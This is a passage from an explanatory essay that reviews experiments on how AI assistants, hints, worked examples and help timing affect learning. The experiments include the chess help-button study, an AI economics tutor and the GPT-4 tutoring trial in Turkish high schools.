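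After the test, the experts described what they had been thinking. Those who had read the speech without notes talked about its imagery, its rhythm and performances they remembered. Of the 11 who had read the notes, seven said they had compared the explanations with their own understanding, and seven said the notes had interrupted their reading. One described moving on to the next line while still unsure whether he or she would have offered the same interpretation. Cognitive load theory predicts this kind of reconciliation. Only one expert said the notes had helped.

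In the table, experts with notes scored slightly lower than students with the same notes on the questions about the whole speech. This result is unusual and should be read with caution, because Kalyuga says that experts usually outscore novices in every condition, even when the effect fully reverses. People who worked with *Othello* for a living very likely understood the speech better than tenth graders did. Distraction or irritation may have affected the experts' written answers more than their understanding.

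The notes also suited experts poorly in ways that an AI assistant could avoid. They appeared between the lines, where they were hard to skip, and they reduced each ambiguous phrase to a single simple meaning. Some experts disagreed with the interpretations. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the harm came from having an explanation at all and how much came from the explanation being too basic. An expert might have welcomed a note about a disputed reading.

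Oksa and colleagues suggested that readers with some knowledge might do best with notes they could open when they wanted. But they warned that this would depend on readers judging their own understanding accurately, since someone can follow the literal meaning of a line and miss the metaphor.

### Testing the effect by changing what people know

Tenth graders and professional actors differ in age, interest and much else besides their knowledge of *Othello*. Researchers can avoid these differences by following the same people as they learn. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which Kalyuga and others trained technical apprentices. At first, the apprentices learned more from diagrams with explanatory text than from diagrams alone. After training, those who saw only the diagrams did better. In a related experiment on writing equations for electrical relay circuits, worked examples were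 at first more effective than exploring the task, but exploring was more effective after more training.

Another approach is to assign knowledge at random, as Günter Daniel Rey and Andreas Fischer did in 2013 with 93 students and a computer program about statistical data analysis. Before using the program, all the students read an introduction to the subject. A randomly chosen half, the "experts", read a version with extra examples and illustrations. Within each half, the researchers randomly chose who would see written explanations of the program's results. One explained that a regression coefficient is how much the predicted value rises when the predictor rises by one point.

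The researchers then tested what students remembered from the program (retention) and whether they could use it on new problems (transfer). In one retention question, students had to identify which method had best captured the link between coffee and alertness. In one transfer question, they had to calculate the expected performance after two cups of coffee, given a coefficient of 4.56 per cup and a performance of 70 after one cup. The expertise reversal effect appeared for transfer but not for retention.

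Random assignment makes this good evidence that knowledge itself changes the value of an explanation. The difference between the tests also fits the theory, since people can remember separate facts one at a time but need to combine several ideas to solve a new problem. But that interpretation is uncertain, because *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Rey and Buchwald, 2011) found that extra text helped novices on both kinds of test. The 104 students in that experiment learned about gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function. The "experts" in both experiments had only a short head start, so neither provides much evidence about people with years of practice.

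### How much to explain when the user's level is unknown

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers, reports that it covered 60 studies, 176 effects and almost 6,000 participants. On average, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with less support, which is a full reversal of moderate size.

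The effect was strongest in higher education, and there were few studies of primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities, so the Shakespeare results stand out. The experts' gap on questions about the whole speech was about 2.9 standard deviations, nearly seven times the average for knowledgeable learners. Tiny groups and extreme differences in knowledge probably explain much of the gap's size.

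More support helps beginners by 0.505 standard deviations on average, slightly more than the 0.428 by which it harms those who know more. If an assistant has no information about a user, who is equally likely to belong to either group, giving more support rather than little would produce an average gain of about 0.04 standard deviations. More support would be the better choice whenever the chance that the user is a beginner exceeds about 46 percent. This preference is slight, and chance alone could account for the difference between the two averages.

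If the assistant identified beginners and gave extra support only to them, the average gain would rise from 0.04 to 0.25 standard deviations. Asking users a few questions at the start could achieve part of that increase, and some systems also reduce support automatically as the learner improves.

Two reasons to lean toward explaining are stronger than the small gap between the averages. A beginner cannot supply a missing explanation, while a knowledgeable user can skip one on a screen if it is separate from the answer. A loss may also matter less to someone who already performs well. Both reasons are weaker if the explanation runs through the whole answer, because an expert then has to read it to find anything else, as the actors had to read the notes.

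Learning & the Brain points out that knowledge and support both vary by degrees, so teachers cannot turn the averages into a rule for a particular class. An assistant would face the same problem with a particular user.

### What it costs to misjudge your own level

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a full explanation changes a user's later test score by 8 − 12*k* points, where *k* is how much she already knows about the task, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A complete beginner gains 8 points and a complete expert loses 4. The effect is zero at *k* = 2/3, so a user who is above that level but thinks she is below it may choose a full explanation that lowers her score.

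An error in judging one's own level does damage only when it puts someone on the wrong side of the threshold. If the analyst's true level is 0.4, the explanation would gain her 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 points. But she believes her level is 0.8, where she would lose 1.6 points, so she declines the explanation and misses that gain. Someone at 0.1 who believes she is at 0.5 overestimates herself by just as much but loses nothing, because she still accepts the explanation.

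We can use the same formula to compare ways of deciding who gets the explanation. Suppose users' levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and users who choose for themselves accept the explanation whenever they think their level is below 2/3.

| Who decides | Users who get the explanation | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The system explains to everyone | All | 2.00 |
| Users choose and judge themselves correctly | Below 0.67 | 2.67 |
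| Users choose but overestimate themselves by 0.2 | Below 0.47 | 2.43 |
| Users choose but overestimate themselves by 0.4 | Below 0.27 | 1.71 |

With these numbers, users learn more when they have control than when everyone gets an explanation, as long as they overestimate themselves by less than a third of the scale. Beyond that point, they learn more without a choice. The figures are made up, and a different formula would move the threshold. But the example shows that choice can be worthwhile even when people judge their own knowledge imperfectly, and that a large, shared bias can eliminate its advantage.

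Studies often report self-knowledge as a correlation, which hides such a bias. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked university students to rate their knowledge before an exam on machine learning and large language models. The ratings correlated with exam scores at 0.71 for general machine learning and 0.60 for language models, where the maximum is 1. These correlations are strong, but they show only that people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. If everyone in the invented example overestimated their level by exactly 0.4, the correlation would be perfect, but a large share of them would still turn down explanations they needed.

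### Explanations to study and answers to use

In the experiments behind the expertise reversal effect, people studied material and were then tested on what they had learned. An AI assistant can also do the user's task. The worked solution helps the analyst because she follows how the price cut took away $110. If the assistant writes the whole report, she can send it to her manager without reading that part. So the finding that beginners need more support doesn't justify giving them finished answers.

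If worked examples help by getting learners to explain the steps to themselves, a bare answer lacks that benefit, and so does a full solution that the user never reads. Liu's answer-seekers did worse later, which fits this account but does not prove it. Greater knowledge does not make handing over the work safe, since skill did not protect players in the chess experiment that INSEAD Knowledge described.

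Even a worked solution may require too little of the learner. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 155 computer science students learning to write logical proofs. All the students solved some problems themselves. For the rest, one group clicked through complete solutions. A second group used hints to fill in missing links between the steps of "guided" examples. A third had to find and correct unmarked errors in "buggy" examples.

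On six later problems without hints, the groups with guided and buggy examples scored about 72 out of 100 for speed, accuracy and efficiency, compared with 68 for those who had clicked through solutions. The best kind of example depended on prior knowledge. Students with low pretest scores applied the rules of logic correctly 78.7 percent of the time if they had used guided examples, compared with 71.8 percent if they had seen complete solutions. Buggy examples did not clearly help these students. Among students with high pretest scores, buggy examples raised accuracy from 74.4 to 82.6 percent.

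The overall advantage was small: a randomly chosen student from either of the better groups would outscore one from the complete-solution group about 56 or 57 percent of the time. Students also spent longer on the guided and buggy examples, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. Still, the results suggest that more knowledgeable learners do not always need less support and can benefit from a harder kind. The analyst might ask the assistant for a flawed analysis and look for the mistake herself.

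None of these studies used a chatbot, which, unlike a fixed text, lets users ask for a simpler explanation or skip to a harder question. Anand and Idan provide a more direct test. They told 179 participants to study large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except large language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56 percent on the final exam and the other group 48 percent. However, 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine from the group with it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

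Prior knowledge did not significantly change the benefit of having ChatGPT. People who knew very little seemed to get no obvious advantage from it, although they should have gained most if it had worked like the notes on *Othello*. The researchers treated this pattern as exploratory. It probably arises because a chatbot mostly explains what people ask about, and beginners may not know what to ask. A well-organised textbook may support them better than an empty chat window.

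Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT a roadmap that listed the essential topics in a sensible order. Beginners with the roadmap scored 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for those who used ChatGPT without it, a difference that was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Beginners who had to study for an extra hour each day without the roadmap scored 37 percent.

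## Choosing when to get help

An explanation that suits the analyst's level can still come at the wrong time. If the assistant shows her how price and volume changed the profit margin before she has tried to work it out, she misses the attempt that would have taught her the method. If the explanation comes after she has been stuck for an hour, she has wasted most of that hour. Either she or the system must choose when she gets help, and two experiments from 2025 seem to offer conflicting evidence about which should.

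In one experiment, chess students with a button for extra help improved less than half as much as students without it. In the other, university students who could question an AI tutor from the start did somewhat better on an economics test than students who had to read alone for ten minutes first. The experiments differed in many ways besides who controlled the timing, and those differences explain much of the conflict between the results.

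### Twelve weeks of chess with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported the chess experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), the participants were 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. Their coaches reminded them to practise, and the researchers paid them $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

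For twelve weeks, alongside their usual coaching, the students used an app to play training games against a chess engine that matched their level. According to the researchers' project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, when a student reached a critical position, the app displayed an alert that an optimal move existed, without showing the move. If the student then chose the best move, the app confirmed it. Otherwise, the app revealed the best move and explained why it mattered.

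Every student got these alerts and this feedback. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button they could press at any point in a game, as often as they liked. It showed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

Students without the button improved their chess performance by 64 percent and those with it by 30 percent, Poulidis wrote in INSEAD Knowledge. These percentage gains can't be compared with effects measured in standard deviations. The gap remained when the researchers retested the students weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine.

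The button users outperformed the other group in training games, where they had help. But the other group improved steadily and eventually caught up, even though its members could not see the best move before choosing their own. Meanwhile, the button users came to rely on help more, asking for it about five times per game in the first week and eleven times by the twelfth, or once every three to four moves.

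Many of them knew this was bad for them. One student told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." In surveys, many said pressing the button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games than those without it.

Playing fewer games could explain part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. The button users gained only 30 percent, so by this rough estimate more than half of the shortfall came from what they did during their games. The true share is probably larger, because players usually learn less from each additional game.

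The harm came from requests about positions that were hard but within reach, where struggling would have taught the student most. Requests about easy positions, or about positions far beyond a student's ability, had little effect on learning. This finding is less certain than the overall difference, because students were randomly assigned the button but chose when to press it.

More motivated students lost much less from having the button, though even they learned less than they would have without it. Poulidis and his co-authors measured motivation by the hours per week students had spent on chess before the experiment. Knowledge at Wharton describes the motivated students as those who played because they enjoyed it, but long hours could also reflect free time or an ambitious parent. Advanced players overused the button just as beginners did.

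Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than chess students who had not joined the experiment and never used the app. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who sign up for twelve weeks of extra training might improve faster anyway. If it is right, the button took away much of the training's benefit but did not leave students worse off than if they had never had the app.

### What the button added

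In the experiment, adding this button made the training less effective. This does not show that choosing when to get help is harmful, because the button also let students see the best move before they had chosen one themselves. Students without the button could see the best move only after committing to their own.

PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* (2026) incorrectly reported that both groups had access to the same overall amount of AI assistance and differed only in when they could get it. Both groups had the same alerts, but one also had the revealed moves, which came to about eleven extra pieces of help per game by the last week. The article also described the automatic help as arriving at predetermined intervals, although the app gave it at critical positions.

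Timing may not explain why learning fell by half, although that account suggests it was the only cause. Revealed moves may teach little no matter who chooses when to show them. If so, an app that automatically showed eleven best moves per game would have done as much harm as the button. Students might also have been able to press a button for plain alerts all day without learning any less.

To find out, researchers would need at least two more groups. In one, the app would reveal best moves at the same points where a matched student had asked for them. In the other, students would have a button that produced only alerts. The chess results don't show whether a hint does less damage than a full answer, which is a question about the form of help.

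Knowledge at Wharton suggests that designers could make learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limit the number of requests per session. The chess experiment tested neither idea. An experiment in Berlin tested a much longer delay, which did not help.

### A forced delay in an economics lesson

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) analysed the results of 334 university students who studied economics in a laboratory. They first read five pages of an introductory textbook and took a baseline test on them, then had 25 minutes to study seven more pages.

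For this part, the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. The control group had only the text. The unrestricted group also had an AI tutor beside the text for the whole 25 minutes, while the delayed group got the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes. The tutor was based on GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages in the course material before answering. All the students then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

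Fischer and her co-authors had predicted that the delay would help, because they expected students with free access to turn to the tutor too soon and read too little. Instead, the unrestricted group outscored the delayed group by 0.21 standard deviations. The unrestricted group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group, while the delayed group scored only 0.13 higher than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

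The article's abstract calls this last difference significant, but its p-value is 0.066. If the delay made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about seven experiments out of a hundred. The usual limit for significance is five, and the body of the article more accurately calls the result "marginally significant". Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from no difference to an advantage of about 0.42 standard deviations for unrestricted access. This is good evidence against a large benefit from the delay, but only weak evidence that the delay did harm.

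The students who could ask at any time read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question and asked more as the session went on. Those in the delayed group sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, then gradually fewer. They sent an average of 7.0 messages in 15 minutes, compared with 6.1 in 25 minutes for the unrestricted group.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that students accumulated questions during the delay, while those with free access could clear up a confusion before reading on. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results. The delayed group also had ten minutes less with the tutor, so the experiment varied the length of access as well as its timing.

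The students recommended reading for even longer before turning to the tutor, with an average answer of about 17 minutes in the control group and about 15.5 in the two tutor groups. Students with free access turned to it sooner than that and seem to have done better for it. The delayed group enjoyed studying more than the control group and felt more confident about the test, but did not score clearly higher. So learners may be better at noticing that they need help with a particular paragraph than at choosing a good general rule for how long to wait.

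Fischer and colleagues also report that the tutor worked best for students who could regulate their own studying. Students who cared little about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 standard deviations from the tutor, and those who cared a lot gained almost nothing. Students who rarely put off their work gained 0.35, compared with about 0.13 for procrastinators, but chance could explain that difference. The researchers call all these results "merely suggestive".

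Those figures combine the unrestricted and delayed groups, so they show only who benefits from having a tutor at all. Fischer and colleagues did not report how the two groups compared at different levels of self-regulation, so we can't conclude that only people with good self-regulation should choose when to get help.

### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Chess | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the AI | 12 weeks | Up to 25 minutes |
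| Help on request | The best move in the current game | Answers to questions about a text |
| Groups compared | Alerts plus a button, or alerts alone | A tutor from the start, or after ten minutes |
| How the system chose the moment | It looked for critical positions | It made everyone wait equally long |
| Immediate reward for asking | A stronger position in the game | A clearer understanding of the text |
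| Final test | Chess without help, repeated weeks later | Multiple-choice questions straight after studying |

The kind of help probably matters most. When a chess student pressed the button, the app did the task the student was there to practise. The economics students had no exercise that the AI could do for them. They could ask for a summary instead of reading closely, but they still had to understand and remember the material, because only the test earned them money. A chess student who wanted to win a training game had an immediate reason to press the button, and the app's leaderboard, which ranked students partly on performance, may have strengthened that reason.

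The length of the experiments could also explain much of the difference in their results. The chess students asked for help more than twice as often at the end as in their first week. The economics students used the tutor for only one laboratory session, which is too short for such a habit to form. Over a semester, they might have started asking sooner and thinking less.

The chess app also used a better form of system control. It used a chess engine to find positions where thinking would be useful, and it withheld the solution until the student had moved. In Berlin, students had to wait ten minutes no matter when they got confused. Users can do better than a fixed delay without being very good at choosing when to get help, but it is much harder to do better than a system that can identify which moments matter.

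Finally, the tests measured different things. Someone can answer questions about seven pages by understanding and remembering what they have just read. Playing chess without help takes skill that people build over many games, so the effects of missed practice have more time to appear.

Together, the experiments support letting people ask questions freely while they study a text, and being cautious about a button that completes the exercise for them. The analyst would be able to ask what a contribution margin is without a waiting period, but a button that separates price from volume for her would call for more caution.

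### Why people ask when they know better

Some chess students kept pressing a button that they believed was holding them back. Present bias, the tendency to give immediate benefits and drawbacks more weight than later ones, explains this better than poor metacognitive monitoring, because the students had judged the button's effect correctly.

Suppose the analyst can solve a problem herself for 6 units of effort, and the skill she gains will be worth 10 units to her later. If she asks for the answer, she spends no effort and gains no skill. Solving the problem is worth 10 − 6 = 4 units, so she should do it. But if she counts later benefits at half their value, the skill feels worth only 5 units and solving the problem feels like a loss of 1, so she asks for the answer.

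A small charge for answers would change her decision. Solving the problem feels like a loss of 1 unit, so she solves it herself if the charge for asking is any higher, such as 1.5. If the problem takes 14 units of effort, however, the effort exceeds even the full value of the skill, so asking is the sensible choice. A charge of 1.5 does not stop her from asking, because solving the problem would feel like a loss of 9.

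| Effort to solve | Best choice | Her choice with no charge | With a charge of 1.5 | With a charge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve |
| 6 | Solve | Ask | Solve | Solve |
| 9 | Solve | Ask | Ask | Solve |
| 14 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

In this example, present bias leads to mistakes only on problems that take between 5 and 10 units of effort. She solves easier problems anyway and is right to ask for help with harder ones. In the chess results, losses were similarly concentrated in positions that were hard but within reach.

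The ideal charge here is 5, the part of the later benefit that she ignores. A much higher charge, such as 10, would do harm because she would struggle through the 14-unit problem when she ought to ask. A real designer would not know these numbers, which vary by person and problem. Someone may also learn nothing from struggling with a hopeless problem, which would make a high charge even more wasteful.

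Present bias does not explain why requests for help doubled in the chess experiment. If the students' impatience and the difficulty of their positions had stayed the same, they would have asked about equally often throughout. Perhaps the help changed their sense of how much effort a game should take. Liu and colleagues suggested that this might happen to people who get used to quick answers.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) describes a different problem, in which resisting temptation is a burden even when people succeed. A junior researcher chooses between a quick project with an immediate payoff and a long one with a larger payoff later. The researcher can do either project alone, which can build skill, or hand it to an AI, which does not. The burden of self-control grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff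 of the option the researcher chooses.

For example, suppose that without AI, the quick project is worth 0.5 now and the long one 0.75 later. Suppose also that the self-control needed to choose the long project reduces its value by 0.6 times the square of the immediate value given up. That reduction is 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15, which leaves the long project worth 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. This is more than 0.5, so the researcher chooses the long project.

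Then an AI becomes available that would raise the immediate payoff of the quick project to 0.9. A researcher who takes the long project without using the AI now gives up an immediate payoff of 0.9, which subtracts 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49 and leaves 0.26. Doing the quick project alone means giving up only 0.4, which subtracts about 0.10 and leaves 0.40. The researcher therefore switches to the quick project without using the AI.

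An extra option can make people worse off, although economists usually assume it cannot because people can ignore it. Because of present bias, the analyst in the earlier example would be better off if she could not ask for the answer to the 6-unit problem. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, an option can do harm even when people turn it down, because resisting it takes effort. AI can also lead people in the model to gain skills they would not otherwise have acquired. Without AI, skilled researchers face more temptation because they gain more from quick work, so some prefer to stay unskilled. AI makes quick work tempting for unskilled researchers too, which removes that advantage of staying unskilled.

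One detail of the chess experiment fits Fudenberg and Levine's model, which they did not test on data. When the researchers asked the button users what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40 percent chose "no tips", more than chose any other option. People who can easily ignore a button have little reason to want it gone, and Glessmer interprets the answer as a wish to avoid the temptation. But the option would presumably have removed the automatic alerts too, so some students may just have found the tips annoying.

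After finishing a task, people also decide whether to ask for feedback. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, by Riedl and Bogert, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that they were far more likely to seek AI feedback when they had succeeded than when they had failed. But feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. Present bias could explain this pattern, since going over a defeat is unpleasant now and useful later, although people might also enjoy going over their best games for other reasons.

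### Charging for each request

Wu and colleagues charged people for help in their experiment with logic puzzles. Each request revealed the place of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. While help was available, a solved puzzle earned one point, worth $0.15. If each request revealed a different object, five were enough to reveal the whole order of six. Someone who bought the full solution would keep half a point at the low price and a tenth of a point at the high one.

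People with the low price asked for help twice as often, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test with a significance threshold of 0.10. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.14. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, so the averages depend on the other 49.

Each group improved from the first unaided stage to the last. People without access to help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those offered help at the high price gained 1.66, and those offered it at the low price gained 1.32. We would expect this order if cheap help replaces practice. However, the researchers report a difference only between the low-price group and the group without help, and again only by the lenient test.

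The evidence on speed was clearer. In the last stage, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had paid the low price took about 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had paid the high price took about 87. Wu and colleagues had assigned the prices randomly, so cheap help may well have caused the slower work. But they compared the groups in several ways, which made it more likely that one difference would stand out by chance.

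The researchers also measured how long people worked before asking for help. Their measure, the "solo share", is the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spends before the first request. Someone who takes 90 seconds and asks for help after 60 has a solo share of two thirds, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. Wu and colleagues averaged these fractions over all the puzzles a person attempted while help was available.

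The researchers estimated that one extra minute of independent work, out of the twenty minutes in which help was available, was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers in the last stage. The uncertainty interval for this relationship barely excluded zero, and it included zero when they added the price groups to the analysis.

Solo share is also a less direct measure of timing than it seems. Seventy-five of the 124 people used no help, including the 42 who had no access to it, so they all had a solo share of 1. Much of the variation is therefore between people who used help and people who didn't, which is little evidence of whether asking after two minutes is better than asking after one. Some people may also have asked sooner because they sensed they were struggling with the puzzles, and improved less because of that same struggle.

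Charges may be a practical way to reduce requests, but there is little evidence so far that they protect learning. The points reward that Maier's team tested had a similar aim. It discouraged people from using the assistant but did not improve their test scores.

### Deciding before the problem starts

People who expect to give in to temptation can make the decision before they are stuck. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* compares the two approaches in the Rush Hour puzzle, with 22 people in each of three groups. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second, plus five cents for each move the AI made. Their bonus was the average amount they had left.

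One group had a help button, another set an idle timer in advance, and a control group had no help. A player in the timer group could ask, for example, for five moves after ten seconds of inactivity. Touching a piece restarted the timer, and players could not change the settings until the next puzzle.

The button and timer groups made similar progress and had similar amounts of money left. On puzzles where they used help, the AI made an average of 24 moves for button users and 21 for timer users, which could easily be due to chance. But with groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. Timer users went 7.3 seconds without acting before help came, compared with 4.7 for button users, and they had a more positive opinion of the AI.

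Both groups controlled when they got help, but the timer users decided before they faced a hard position. If present bias had been the main reason for asking, the timer users should have chosen clearly less help than the button users, and there is little sign that they did. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting present bias, because every second of thinking cost money and players had no reason to care how good they would be at Rush Hour the following week. The study did not test players without help afterwards, so nobody knows whether deciding in advance would have preserved more of their skill.

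An assistant for learners could work in a similar way. The analyst might decide on Monday morning that the assistant should withhold finished analyses until she has worked for twenty minutes, perhaps with the right to lift that restriction later. The Berlin results suggest that making her wait for simple explanations too would be a mistake.

Her employer could go further and let the system always decide when she gets help, but this might have its own drawbacks. In the first experiment of *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, 121 high school students had to use a system that recommended help with physics for five weeks. Low achievers who received AI-generated hints improved by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers showed no significant gain in physics, and their self-regulated learning (how well they managed their own studying) fell by 0.48 standard deviations. The content of the help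 may have contributed to that decline, but students also get less practice in judging when they need help if the system decides for them.

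## Choosing between answers, hints and explanations

The chess experiment did not show whether students learned less because they chose when to get help or because the help showed them the best move. Experiments can separate these two explanations by letting everyone ask freely and varying only the reply.

These experiments suggest that the reply matters more. Many people let an assistant do the exercises they are supposed to practise, and they learn less. But people have also learned to write better letters by reading finished ones, and assistants that withhold answers do not always teach more than those that explain. The effect depends largely on whether the help replaces the skill the person will need later.

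### How much work each form of help leaves

The analyst could ask for at least five forms of help with the profit margin. The table starts with the form that leaves her the most work.

| Form of help | What the assistant gives her | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A warning that something in the cost lines looks unusual | Find the problem, choose a method and carry it out |
| Hint | A suggestion to look for one-off charges first | Choose a method and carry it out |
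| Explanation | A general account of how to separate price from volume | Apply the method to her own figures |
| Worked example | A full solution for a different company | Work out which steps carry over and repeat them |
| Finished answer | The analysis of this quarter | Read and check it, if she wants to |

How much the assistant helps depends on whether it has solved the problem in front of her, not on how much it writes. A page-long worked example can give less help than a single number that answers her question. A step-by-step solution for her own quarter belongs in the last row, because she can copy the final line without reading the rest. *The Effortless Trap* (2026), a review of ways to teach with AI, similarly treats a related solved problem as a useful hint, provided the tool does not show the solution to the current one.

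### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics classes

The clearest evidence on the form of help comes from the high school mathematics experiment that Maier and colleagues cited. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) compared two AI assistants with no AI among nearly 1,000 students in Turkey. The experiment took place in late 2023 and used GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's.

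An earlier version of the article, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- Students without AI had their notes and textbook.
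- Students with the plain chatbot also had GPT-4, which had instructions to help them solve the current problem.
- Students with the tutor had GPT-4 with longer instructions. It had to ask what they had tried, start with small hints and never reveal the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

The table adds the estimated effect of each assistant to the average score of the students without AI.

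| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a plausible range from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two. The tutor therefore removed the harm, but students who used it learned no more than they would have from a textbook, despite their higher practice scores.

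Students with the plain chatbot did not notice their decline, and those with the tutor mistakenly thought they had done better on the exam.

Students in both AI groups decided when and how often to ask, but the groups differed in what they could get by asking. Control over timing is unlikely to have caused the harm, since the tutor group had the same control and lost little or nothing.

The two assistants differed in more than whether they gave answers. The plain chatbot had no solutions to consult, and when the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Students might have done worse because it taught them wrong methods. If so, they should have struggled most on exam problems that resembled the practice problems on which the chatbot reasoned badly, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this.

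The evidence of copying was better. The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were checking the work should have caught arithmetic errors more easily. Practice scores also counted toward final grades, which gave students an immediate reason to copy. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but this would make copying more rewarding.

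The fraction experiments support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues reported that people who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer problems at the end than on the pretest, while those who asked for hints solved 5 points more. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because people in the fraction experiments chose their own form of help.

### Revealing more of the answer or less

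In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people only part of an answer avoids the harm that whole answers may do. Their 132 participants worked on the same six-object logic puzzles, in the same three stages, as in the experiment on charging for help. In the middle stage, two of the three groups could ask for help once per puzzle, giving up a fifth of the point they earned by solving it. A request revealed the place of one object in one group and the places of three in the other.

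Six objects can stand in 720 orders. Knowing one object's place leaves 120 possible orders, and knowing three leaves only 6, even before the player reads the clues. Revealing three places solves most of the puzzle, but the player still has to work out the rest.

While help was available, people who could reveal three places did better than the group without AI on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. People who could reveal one place did no better than that group. When everyone worked alone again, the three-place group did about as well as the group without AI, and the one-place group did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that revealing one place interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes that place was already clear from the clues.

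This result needs to be replicated before anyone designs an assistant around it. The later harm met only a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08), as did the immediate benefit of the larger piece. The researchers compared each kind of help with no AI, but did not report whether the two kinds differed from each other in the final stage.

The average for the three-place group may combine opposite effects on weaker and stronger players. Players in this group who started with below-average skill finished at 2.63 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 3.36 for similar players without AI. Those who started with more skill finished at 5.19, compared with 4.82 without AI. The weaker players asked for help on 37 percent of puzzles and the stronger ones on 22 percent.

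Heavy use was generally associated with worse results. People who asked the AI for help on more than 40 percent of puzzles later took about 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78 for people with similar initial scores who had used no AI. Those who asked less often did at least as well as similar non-users. Matching people on initial scores does not rule out other differences, such as how much they cared about the task.

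The one-place help was also a poor example of a hint. It gave away part of the answer without explaining it, whereas a teacher might have pointed to the clue worth reading first. The experiment is a reason to be wary of giving fragments of answers, but it doesn't show whether hints about method do any harm.

### When finished work teaches

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI tool that did the whole task could improve the work people later did without the tool. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter on their own, some did so with the tool, and the rest did not practise.

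The tool showed the original letter on the left and a complete rewrite on the right. In the published example, it turned a letter with a very long opening sentence into a short letter with a bulleted list of the applicant's strengths. Users could edit the rewrite before submitting it.

Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. People who had practised with the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, and the gap was 0.41 a day later. The tool users had put in less effort during practice, making only about a quarter as many keystrokes. Those who had practised alone did no better the next day than those who had not practised.

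A further experiment with 2,003 people tested whether the rewrite had worked as an example. Some participants only saw an AI-written letter they could not edit. They improved as much as people who used the tool and more than people who practised alone, so reading a good letter seems to have been enough.

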